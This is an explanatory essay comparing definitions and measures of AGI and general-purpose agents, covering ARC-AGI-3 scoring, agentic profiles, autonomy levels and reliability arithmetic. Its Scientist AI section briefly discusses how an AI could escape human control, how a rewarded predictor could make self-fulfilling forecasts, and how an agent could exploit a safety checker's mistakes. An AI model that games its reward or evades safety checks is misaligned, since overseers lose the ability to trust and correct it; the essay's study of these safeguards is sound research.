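Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single kind of average. The method raises each score to a power p, takes the ordinary average of the results, and then takes the p-th root. When p is 1, this gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and negative values of p give low scores even more weight. Fourati then averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 24% instead of 58%, and GPT-4 7% instead of 27%.

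Fourati is right that an ordinary average hides serious weaknesses, but the figure of 24% depends heavily on two choices. The first is how to treat a score of zero. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati reports 16% because the calculation replaces a zero with one-millionth of full marks. Replacing it with 1% would give a geometric mean of about 39%. The second choice is the range of p. GPT-5's score is close to zero when p is negative, so half of the range adds almost nothing to the average. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead would raise the 24% to about 46%.

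In support of the lower figure, Fourati notes that versions of GPT-5 scored only about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because there is no reason to expect percentages from two such different tests to match. Fourati's breakdown of each ability is more useful because it shows that GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning is a total that hides a zero for adaptation.

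A strict average such as the geometric mean can also give people absurd scores. A blind professor would score zero overall because of a zero for visual processing. The ordinary average would give the professor a more reasonable 90%, but it would give the same score to someone who couldn't form any new memories. No formula that treats all ten abilities alike can account for which one is missing and how much else depends on it, so the full profile is more informative than any of these totals.

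### How efficiently can it learn something new?

Legg and Hutter observed in 2007 that someone who solves a hard problem immediately may be showing experience rather than intelligence. Chollet made this distinction central to his 2019 definition, which measures general intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of how well it performs a particular task. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which describes the latest test from the foundation he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

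In Chollet's first test, the test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one into the other. Each puzzle was different, so memorising answers didn't help. But once AI could generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, developers could train a model so thoroughly that it had little left to learn during the test. The foundation suspects this happened, perhaps by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct ARC code numbers for the colours, although the prompt never mentioned them.

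ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The AI sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. It gets no instructions, so it has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games don't use words, numbers or familiar pictures, so general knowledge is little help. The designers checked that random play would solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

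There are 25 public games and 110 private ones. According to *Schema* (2026), a paper on agents that explore unknown environments, the public games have 183 levels in total. The private games are harder and deliberately different, so that practising on the public set helps less.

An AI's score on a level depends on how many moves it needs:

Level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If a person needs 10 moves and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio of human moves to AI moves makes it hard to score well by trying everything. A level is worth at most 115%, which stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the results. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player learned earlier. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which announced the plans for the test, expressed hope that this kind of scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how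 efficiently people and AI learn.

An AI that matched the human move count on every level would be doing better than an average adult could. The count comes from a roughly middle-ranked performer among the people who finished the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. The ARC Prize Foundation describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. It had ten members of the public try each game, and a game could qualify if only two of them completed it, although more people completed many of the games.

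The foundation doesn't allow harnesses built for the games in its official scores. In an early experiment, a harness made by researchers who had seen some of the public games raised the model Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The harness contained human insight about a particular kind of game, and that insight didn't transfer. So the rule makes sense for a test of learning, though a customer who only wanted the games finished would want to use the harness.

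AI systems scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026 and have improved greatly since then. A perfect score would not establish that a system is AGI, because the games test one kind of learning in a small world with a few controls. They do not test skills such as reading a contract or dealing with a difficult customer. The foundation says that its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that it will need new versions as AI advances.

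### Does generality depend on the choice of tasks?

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that it makes no sense to call a system AGI without specifying the possible tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. Majumdar then sets nine requirements, including breadth, fast learning, robustness and autonomy. Morris and colleagues keep autonomy separate.

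The proof that generality is relative uses an AI that is good at one task and bad at another. The AI passes if the test consists only of the first task and fails if it consists only of the second. The proof is correct, but nobody would accept a single task as a test of generality, so it doesn't show that sensible tests would give different verdicts.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from being AGI, but the mathematics supports this only if the system is already at the limit of failures allowed. Suppose the standard allows an AI to fail 5% of tasks, and it fails 1%. To push it over the limit, you would have to replace about 4% of the tasks with ones it can't do. Still, an office's work could easily differ from a benchmark by more than that.

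Majumdar also concludes that no program could correctly decide, for every possible AI, whether it is AGI. The argument relies on Rice's theorem, which says that no program can determine from the code of every other program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. But the theorem applies to programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's definition gives the AI limited time. If the list of tasks is finite, an evaluator could in principle run the AI on all of them. Evaluators also don't need a method that works for every conceivable AI. Testing one system on a large random sample of tasks would give good evidence about how it handles the rest.

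Majumdar goes too far in concluding that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they specify the tasks. A car's fuel consumption depends on the route and the load, but people can still compare cars by driving them along the same route. Similarly, someone who predicts when AI will be able to do any job at a computer has chosen a set of tasks, even if its edges are vague. Legg and Hutter went further and assigned a weight to every environment that a computer could simulate, although other people may reasonably reject their weights.

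Still, anyone who claims that a system is general should specify the tasks, their weights and the resources. Existing measures vary widely in how fully they specify these.

| Measure | Tasks | Weights | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Every environment that a computer could simulate | Simpler environments count more | No limit on computing |
| Morris and colleagues | A wide range of cognitive tasks, not listed | Not specified | Whether to allow tools may depend on the task |
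| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten mental abilities | Each ability counts equally | Speed is one of the ten abilities; search tools can hide a poor memory |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | Games count equally, later levels count more | Counts moves but not computing |

Resources get the least attention, though they can make a large difference. Because ARC-AGI-3 doesn't count reasoning as a move, an AI that thinks for hours before each key press can get the same score as one that moves immediately. The foundation's leaderboard shows the cost of each run next to its score, so readers can tell the two apart.

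## What makes an AI system a general-purpose agent?

A general-purpose agent chooses its own actions to pursue a goal, and users can give it many different kinds of goals. Most definitions of "agent" since the 1990s mention goals and actions, often with extra conditions. Few mention the range of tasks, because a system can be an agent without being general-purpose.

### Definitions of "agent" since 1995

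Computer scientists used the word "agent" decades before they had large language models. According to Bent's *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), the earliest indexed AI paper to use it is a 1973 paper that Carl Hewitt co-wrote. About twenty years later, Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed people who built agents, just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings report the remark in *Intelligent Agents* (1995) and try to answer the question, partly because they feared that "agent" would become a "noise" term.

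Wooldridge and Jennings distinguish a weak notion of an agent from a stronger one. Under the weak notion, an agent works without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The weak notion is not very demanding. They quote two researchers who thought agents could be "as simple as subroutines", although most would be larger.

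Under the stronger notion, an agent is also a system that people describe or design in terms of beliefs, intentions and obligations. But such descriptions can fit almost anything. The computer scientist Yoav Shoham pointed out that you could treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. This description is coherent but useless, because we already have a simpler explanation of how a switch works. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore reserve the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description involves beliefs and desires. Under this definition, a program could be an agent to its users but not to an engineer who understands it well enough to explain it mechanically.

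Companies that sell agents now define them more practically. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* calls them "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". The company's developer page *Agents* adds that they use a language model to make decisions and always work within guardrails, or limits on what they may do. OpenAI's *Building agents* excludes chatbots that only answer questions. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents OpenAI's definition alongside Anthropic's, which describes language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage" and keep control over how they do a task.

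| Definition | What it requires that the others don't | Something it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | Communication with other agents | A robot vacuum cleaner that works alone |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, stronger notion | A description in terms of beliefs and intentions that is simpler than any alternative | A light switch |
| OpenAI | Work on somebody's behalf, within guardrails | Simulated villagers that cook breakfast and plan their day, but act for nobody |
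| Anthropic | A language model that decides how to do the work | A program that uses a language model but always follows the same fixed steps |

Anthropic's condition helps separate agents from ordinary automation. A program that summarises every incoming email and then files it may use a language model at both steps, but the programmer chose the steps. The condition is too narrow to define agents in general, though, because it excludes any driverless car that runs without a language model. Bent similarly criticises recent work that considers only language models. Two papers at the same AI conference had "agents" in their titles, but one connected several language models to make medical decisions, while the other trained programs by trial and error to play games such as hide-and-seek.

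OpenAI's requirement that an agent have guardrails is sensible for a product, but it fits the definition of a safe agent better than that of an agent in general, because a system without guardrails can still act.

None of these definitions requires an agent to do more than one kind of task. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) notes that AI systems that pursue goals are an old idea, and that developers became excited about general-purpose ones because of progress in language models. Language models matter here because they accept instructions in ordinary words. A user can ask the same agent to compare insurance policies and then fix a spreadsheet, without anyone writing a new program.

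### Agency as a matter of degree

Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent and five scales that measure how much of an agent a system is. To qualify, a system must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment, pursue goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and keep track of the state of its environment between interactions. Simple chatbots and programs that only sort pictures into categories do not meet these requirements.

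Bent calls what the five scales measure "agenticness". Lassiter and Bent have since collected ways of measuring each one.

| Dimension | What it means | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | How well the system perceives and changes its surroundings | The shortest route to a target divided by the route taken, or zero if it never arrives |
| Learning and adaptation | How much it improves with experience and adjusts to new conditions | Its score after seeing a few examples, minus its score without any |
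| Autonomy | How far it works without guidance, even when something goes wrong | How often a supervisor has to step in |
| Goal-directed behaviour | How well it forms, understands and pursues objectives | The percentage of tasks in which it reaches the intended goal |
| Temporal coherence | How consistent its memory, context and intentions stay over time | Of the steps that depend on earlier information, the percentage that use it correctly |

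A robot that travels 20 metres to reach something 10 metres away would score 50% on the navigation measure.

Temporal coherence is the least familiar of the five. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works on the subject, found the term only in Bent's account, although other researchers had discussed memory under different names. A simple test is to ask an agent to find Mike's email address and then write to him, since the second step depends on the result of the first. One proposal that Lassiter and Bent cite sets the pass mark at 95% for tasks of two or three steps and 70% for tasks of eight or more. The 70% mark is lenient, because a single mistake can send an email to the wrong person, yet if ten steps of a long task each depended on earlier information, an agent could get three of them wrong and still pass.

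Bent rates systems on each scale as threshold, intermediate or advanced. A standard robot vacuum cleaner is at the threshold level for interacting with its environment and for goals, because it has simple sensors and a single job. It is intermediate for autonomy and temporal coherence, because it works alone, keeps a map and remembers where its charger is. It can't improve with experience. An assistant that manages a calendar, plans travel and makes phone calls for its user is at the threshold level for learning and intermediate for everything else.

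This scheme is inconsistent about learning. Bent rejects older "expert systems", which apply a fixed set of rules, partly because they can't learn. But learning isn't one of the three minimum requirements, and the vacuum cleaner counts as an agent without being able to learn.

A bigger limitation when studying general-purpose agents is that none of the five scales measures breadth. The vacuum cleaner and the assistant get the same rating on two of the scales, although one cleans floors and the other handles much of a person's administration. Lassiter and Bent discuss generality, but only as one component of learning and adaptation. One of Bent's examples of advanced learning is a highly agentic system that only manages traffic. It works across several city districts, learns from new combinations of weather and congestion, and transfers what works in one district to another.

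The word "agentic" has another meaning. A February 2026 paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses "agentic AI" to mean several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over long periods (quoted in Inria, 2026). By that definition, a single agent isn't agentic AI, however capable it is.

### A framework that includes generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a separate property of AI agents, alongside autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. They rate each property from 0 to 5 to help regulators, who might otherwise apply the same rules to very different systems.

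The paper originally defined AI agents as systems that act "across multiple domains", which would seem to exclude AlphaGo, the Go-playing program it uses as an example. 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on the version that *Nature* published in August 2026, gives the definition as "one or more domains". The newer wording is better because it lets a narrow system count as an agent and leaves the generality scale to measure breadth.

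The autonomy scale, adapted from the one for self-driving cars, runs from a system that depends entirely on a person to one that needs no oversight. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and affect an environment, and it depends on how much control the agent has and how much the environment matters. An agent that can only observe scores 0. For other agents, limited, intermediate and comprehensive control are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. A simulated environment adds nothing, a "mediated" one, where the agent affects the world only through people, adds 1, and a physical one adds 2. AlphaGo has limited control of a simulated game, so it scores 1. A robot with comprehensive control of a physical environment would score 5.

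Bank transfers don't fit this scheme well. An agent that moves money isn't in a simulation, doesn't handle physical objects and may not need a person to carry out its decision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify an AI with similar abilities as mostly mediated, but acknowledge that it can also act more directly. They describe the scoring as initial guidance that needs refinement.

At the low end of goal complexity, an agent pursues a single goal directly. Further up, agents break a goal into subgoals and balance them against each other, and at the top they set their own goals and interpret vague instructions. Goal complexity is separate from generality. 凤凰网 gives the example of a system that manages air traffic for the whole world, which would have extremely complex goals in one domain. A simple household assistant might do basic tasks in many areas of life.

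The generality scale has five steps above zero, which is for a system that can't do any task.

| Level | What the agent can do | Systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | Master one task, without being able to transfer the skill even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Master a set of closely related tasks, such as board games | Waymo's driverless car |
| G.3 | Work successfully in several domains that need different mental abilities, such as language and logic | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
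| G.4 | Work successfully in most domains of human cognitive work | None |
| G.5 | Do every human cognitive task | None |

G.3 is a reasonable place to start calling an agent general-purpose. G.5 would meet most definitions of AGI.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer this scale as an alternative to the grid in "Levels of AGI", which has only two columns, narrow and general. A program that can play any board game is broader than a chess engine, but both go in the narrow column. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want finer distinctions because an agent's breadth affects how many parts of the economy it could disrupt. Their objection to the grid is fair, but it applies less to the underlying definition, since Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, and a range can be wider or narrower.

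The alternative has a weakness too, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel never say what it takes to "master" a task. Lassiter and Bent, who point this out, suggest borrowing from research on human behaviour, which looks at how accurately someone performs and how often they repeat that performance. The choice of standard could change a rating completely. Suppose an office agent attempts any kind of computer work and succeeds 80% of the time at each kind. It might reach G.4 if mastery means 75%. If mastery means 90%, it has mastered nothing, but G.0 doesn't fit because it can do the tasks. Like the definition in "Levels of AGI", this scale mixes how many kinds of task an agent can do with how well it does them.

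### Two agentic profiles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the set of four ratings an agentic profile. Newer models have since replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024, but its profile is still useful to compare with that of Waymo's car.

| Dimension | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo's driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3: carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision | A.4: drives without human control, but may ask for help in unusual situations |
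| Efficacy | E.3: acts mostly through people, but can also operate a computer | E.4: moves through real traffic, where it may be impossible to undo a mistake |
| Goal complexity | GC.4: coordinates several objectives over long sequences of actions | GC.4: plans routes and avoids obstacles while balancing safety, speed and comfort |
| Generality | G.3: uses language, computers and analysis in several domains | G.2: does the group of tasks that make up driving and navigation |

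The car equals or beats Claude on everything except generality, but only Claude is a general-purpose agent. Agents therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from least to most advanced, with general-purpose agents at the top.

ChatGPT-3.5, which had no tools, gets the same rating for generality as Claude 3.5 Sonnet but is one level lower on the other three dimensions. This fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view that adding tools can change an agent's profile even if the underlying model stays the same. But Claude was also a better model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the tools.

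### General-purpose agents as products

OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* gives ChatGPT in agent mode as an example of a ready-made agent, unlike the custom agents that companies can build for their own staff or products. The guide describes an agent as a system that plans, decides and acts to achieve a goal, changes its approach as it learns more, and can complete complex tasks. This describes how an agent works, and it would apply to research for a sales meeting as well as to a software project.

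Users can choose among many kinds of work for ChatGPT's agent mode or Manus, whereas a refund agent does only the kind its developers chose.

Much of this breadth comes from tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe how Anthropic enabled Claude 3.5 to look at screenshots, move a cursor and click. An agent that controls a screen can try to use almost any program a person can, not just those it has been specifically connected to, such as a calendar. Its developers don't have to think of every task beforehand, so they can't have tested it on all of them.

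### The label sets no standard of skill

An office agent that gets one task in five wrong is still a general-purpose agent, and so is one that makes sensible plans but usually fails to carry them out.

Bent describes terminology from 1993 in which an agent is "capable" if it has the means to do a task, and "successful" to the extent that it actually does it. Calling a system a "general-purpose agent" is mostly a claim about capability in this sense.

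Some definitions suggest that an agent succeeds at its tasks. In OpenAI's definition, agents "accomplish" tasks, and its white paper, *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, comes closer to requiring dependability. In the passage that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote, agentic systems take actions that "consistently contribute" to achieving goals over an extended period. But the passage doesn't specify how consistently, and an action can contribute to a goal that the agent never reaches. In practice, people still call a product an agent after it fails at a task.

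A general-purpose agent must meet some minimum standard of competence, or a program that pressed random keys in response to every request would be the most general agent. Bent's requirement for planning over several steps rules out such a program. An agent's actions must at least make sense as attempts to reach the goal, but this standard is far below what anyone would expect of an employee.

"AGI" is different because most definitions require a certain level of performance, so an AI that is much worse than people at most cognitive tasks isn't AGI. The main exception is "Levels of AGI", which has an "Emerging AGI" level that includes systems as weak as the ChatGPT of 2023.

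## Can an AI be general without being autonomous?

A chatbot that can discuss almost any subject but takes no action is general without being autonomous. Whether such a system could be AGI is more controversial, partly because people use "autonomous" in two senses. The word can describe what a system could do unaided or what its operators allow it to do. Most airline captains could fly passengers without a co-pilot, but airlines don't let them, so they are autonomous only in the first sense.

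### Ability and permission

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Feng and colleagues (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's developers design it to work without the user's involvement. This is closer to permission than to ability. The essay's five levels of autonomy are each named after the role left to the user. The example used to illustrate them is a hypothetical agent that helps with a research report on the use of generative AI in the United States, with the same model and tools at every level.

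| Level | User's role | How the agent works on the report | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages on request | Plan and direct all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edit the plan or take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the research and asks which topics to explore further | Comment, pause the agent or request changes, but not take over |
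| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a password or reaches an important decision | Approve or reject what it proposes |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the whole report alone | Watch the logs or switch the agent off |

At level 1, the agent may be able to plan the report, but its developers leave the planning to the user. So a capable agent can run at low autonomy. A weak agent can also run at high autonomy if its job is simple enough, such as doing calculations in the background all day.

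Scales like this are older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea machines remotely.

Operators can also restrict an agent's tools. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts two agents. One has powerful tools but little autonomy, because it can update a database only when a person triggers each step. The other works continuously with a high degree of autonomy, but its tools only let it read information.

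*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, based on how much of the program's behaviour the model controls. Its top level is for systems that write and run new code. Feng and colleagues might put the same system at level 4 if it had to ask the user before important steps. "Fully autonomous" can therefore mean different things even in papers about the same kind of agent.

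Permission and ability are also difficult to measure separately. Lassiter and Bent find that most tests of autonomy rely on tests of capability. Feng and colleagues propose running an agent without help, then gradually adding user involvement until the agent reaches a pass mark. An agent that passes without help is at level 5. But an agent might fail without help either because it can't do the task or because its developers told it to wait for approval. To find out what it could do unaided, testers would have to switch off the approval rules.

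In practice, agents may do much less alone than they could. METR estimated that a model could do tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In a report that Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compares this estimate with the use of its coding agent, Claude Code, where only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 42 minutes and most were much shorter. Anthropic warns against comparing the figures directly, because METR's figure is the time a person would need and the other is the time Claude ran. In real use, Claude also pauses to ask questions, and users interrupt it.

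A definition of AGI should be based on a system's abilities rather than its permissions. Otherwise, a company could change whether a system counts as AGI just by changing what it is allowed to do.

### The view that language models were already AGI

If AGI requires only general ability, a chatbot could qualify. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that people would come to see the chatbots of the time as the first true AGI. They compared these chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by modern standards. People still regard ENIAC as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could be programmed to do many kinds of calculation.

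Their main evidence was that users could describe a new task in a prompt, or give a few examples, and the model would attempt it without further training, so it could do things its designers had never imagined. They would still call a system narrow if it could do only the tasks its engineers had thought to train it on, however many there were.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig don't make agency a condition for AGI. They agree that a screwdriver has no agency, but they find the question harder for a model that can take on arbitrary tasks and write prompts for itself, and they leave it open. They also discuss a test that the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million online. They thought the chatbots they were already calling AGI could in principle do each step, such as finding a product and negotiating with a manufacturer, but could not yet carry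 out the whole plan reliably. They thought models that could do so were probably imminent.

The ENIAC comparison is convincing about breadth but less so about performance. A slow computer eventually finishes its calculation, but a model that lacks the skill for a job may never manage it. Marcus rejected the essay within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, comparing it to the premature optimism about computer vision in the 1960s.

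Agüera y Arcas defended the view again in September 2026. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser. He argues that predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language can do many other things too. Musser notes that people, by contrast, can lose their language to brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't separate language and reasoning so cleanly.

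Other researchers told Musser that current systems fall short. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text and use far less computing power. Goertzel finds that OpenAI's Astra works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark. Both chatbots and agents could have these shortcomings, so adding autonomy wouldn't fix them.

In their 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen and colleagues don't count autonomy towards intelligence at all. According to Johnson, they do think that its growth makes responsible design and shared governance urgent. They look for three tiers of evidence:

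- basic literacy and adequate conversation
- expert work, such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries

They conclude that language models have reached the first two, and they don't require the third because few people reach it.

Conversation and exam problems are poor tests of self-direction, because somebody else always decides what the system should do next. A system could do very well at both and still never notice a problem nobody asked about.

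### The case for requiring self-direction

Suppose a woman can answer almost any question but never does anything unless asked. She doesn't cook, pay the rent or warn anyone about a fire. Few people would say she was as capable as an average adult. If AGI means an AI as capable as an average adult, an AI that behaves like her isn't AGI.

Some people with damage to structures deep in the brain may sit for hours doing nothing, yet hold a conversation or solve a problem when somebody prompts them. Neurologists call this auto-activation deficit. Some of these patients do well on intelligence tests but need a lot of help with daily life, which suggests that a passive AI could be intelligent without being as capable as a typical adult.

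Some researchers treat autonomy as part of human-level ability. In the summary of a talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggests that the ability to act as an agent may be the largest remaining gap between AI and human-level intelligence, apart from control of a body. In a podcast conversation recounted in TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI*, Aguirre describes current systems as tools that "sit there until you ask them to do something". He thinks only people currently combine intelligence, generality and autonomy. His definition of "full" AGI in *Keep the Future Human* excludes systems that need help or oversight, and OpenAI's charter also requires AGI to be "highly autonomous".

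A definition that requires self-direction has to specify how much. A sensible requirement is that an AI with a broad responsibility, such as keeping an office supplied, notices that the printer paper is running out and does something about it. Requiring only that the AI act unprompted would be too weak, since a timer that starts the model every morning would meet that standard. Requiring it to choose its own goals in life would demand more than employers expect of their workers.

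### Tool AI and Scientist AI

Aguirre and Bengio both consider autonomy important to human-level AI and want developers to avoid combining it with great intelligence and generality, at least until they know how to do so safely. In Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre calls the alternative "Tool AI". The least worrying tools have only one of the three properties. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. A system with two is more useful but needs more care.

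Tool AI can include powerful general systems if they are under guaranteed human control. People must make the important decisions, and where a system does act alone, its developers must estimate the probability of failure numerically and justify the estimate. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proofs could eventually provide some of these guarantees, such as that a person can always switch a system off. He also suggests combining several AI systems and ordinary programs, none of them close to AGI, into a general, capable system that people can still monitor.

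This approach mostly limits what a system is allowed to do. If a system could do any job alone but had to leave the important decisions to people, they would be using it as a tool, but it might still have the abilities of an AGI. The guarantees matter because without them, somebody might remove the restriction.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals, and would only estimate probabilities. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", meaning the actions available to a system, and argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control. One part of the Scientist AI would generate theories that explain the evidence. Another would take a question and a possible answer, and use the theories to estimate how likely the answer is to be true.

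Scientist AI is also meant to learn from human writing and understand people without copying their opinions or goals. If somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, the training data would record only that this person had made the claim. The system would then look for the best explanation of why they made it, which might be that they belonged to a group with false beliefs.

Training would never reward the system for the effects of its answers. Suppose it got a reward whenever a published forecast came true. It might learn to make forecasts that cause themselves, such as predicting a heavy election defeat that persuades the losing side's voters to stay at home. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, avoid this by training on a fixed set of data. They derive a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one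 whose answers would carry too high a risk of serious harm even with a safety check:

Chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

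Those figures are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C should both be small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which the training would not reward. This argument depends on assumptions that still need testing. According to *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, the paper proposes experiments to test them. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes.

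A successful Scientist AI would be general without being autonomous. It could answer questions about medicine, law or physics, and check whether another AI's planned action was likely to cause harm. It might count as AGI to someone who requires only general ability, but not to someone who also requires self-direction.

### Can a harness turn a general model into an agent?

The main difficulty for these designs is that a user can put a passive model inside a harness that acts on its outputs. Suppose a harness is set up to get a late delivery in by Friday. It lists three possible emails to the supplier and queries the model for the probability that each will work. The model outputs 40%, 55% and 70%, so the harness sends the third email and includes the supplier's reply in its next query. The system as a whole is pursuing a goal, even though the model has only estimated probabilities.

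In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then carrying out the answers. They proposed using another copy of Scientist AI to block dangerous questions and answers.

Bengio has since made the conversion part of the plan. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said he was working on an agentic version that would choose actions by using the predictor to estimate how likely they were to achieve the user's goal safely. A separately trained agent could learn to exploit the safety check's mistakes, so Bengio would use the same neural network for both the agent and the check, and train it not to rely on actions whose risks it was unsure about. He conceded that somebody could still remove the safety check on purpose. The July 2026 paper leaves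 the safety of agents built on the predictor for later work.

The harness objection shows that "non-autonomous" describes a whole system better than it describes a model, but not that every general model is already a competent agent. In early 2026, some people argued that AI had enough raw intelligence to be AGI and only needed the right harness. Todd replied that some of the gaps seemed to be in the models' own skills. He added that even if they weren't, building the harness was "a big part of the challenge", and there was no AGI until somebody had built it.

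Todd is right if AGI means something an employer could use, because an employer can't use a model that still needs a harness that nobody has invented yet. His second argument is weaker against Chen and colleagues, who are asking whether the model is intelligent. A simple loop is enough to make a model an agent, but managing a two-week project also takes memory, good judgement about when to check on things, and a way to recover from mistakes.

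### Four combinations

The table below sorts real systems by how they normally run. Operators could move Manus to the low-autonomy column by requiring approval before every action, but changing AlphaFold's permissions would not make it general.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low generality** | AlphaFold: predicts a protein's shape when a researcher asks | Waymo's driverless car: chooses its own route and manoeuvres, but only drives |
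| **High generality** | ChatGPT in its original 2022 form: answers questions on almost any subject, but the user has to act on the answers | Manus: plans and carries out web research, software development and online purchases |

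## How reliable must a general agent be to stand in for a person?

An agent can stand in for a person if it fails no more often and no more seriously than that person would, without needing more supervision. This is hard on long tasks because small chances of failure add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of completing a 100-step task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Completing 90% of such tasks requires a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

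| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If any mistake ruins the whole task, an agent that gets 1% of its steps wrong will finish about 37% of its 100-step tasks. But people often notice and fix their mistakes, and agents sometimes do too. If the agent repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and it will finish about 90% of those tasks.

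The arithmetic also assumes that a step is no harder in a long task than in a short one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested this with two open reasoning models. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which both versions shared. Much of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. The task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to office work. Still, multiplying the success rates of short tasks could overestimate the success rate of long ones.

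### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent has a 90% chance of success on each try, its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, which researchers call pass@5, is 99.999% (1 − 0.1^5). Its chance of succeeding all five times, which they call pass^5, is only 59% (0.9^5).

Whether an agent must succeed every time or only once in several attempts depends on the work. A mathematician looking for a proof can use an agent that fails four times out of five, if a proof checker identifies the correct attempt. A company whose customers make the same request five times a day needs the agent to handle all five correctly.

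Both figures apply only if the agent has the same 90% chance of success on every task. Suppose instead that it always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other 10. Its average, pass@5 and pass^5 are then all 90%. An average score of 90% is therefore compatible with a pass^5 anywhere from 59% to 90%, and only repeated runs can narrow that range.

### Measuring four kinds of reliability

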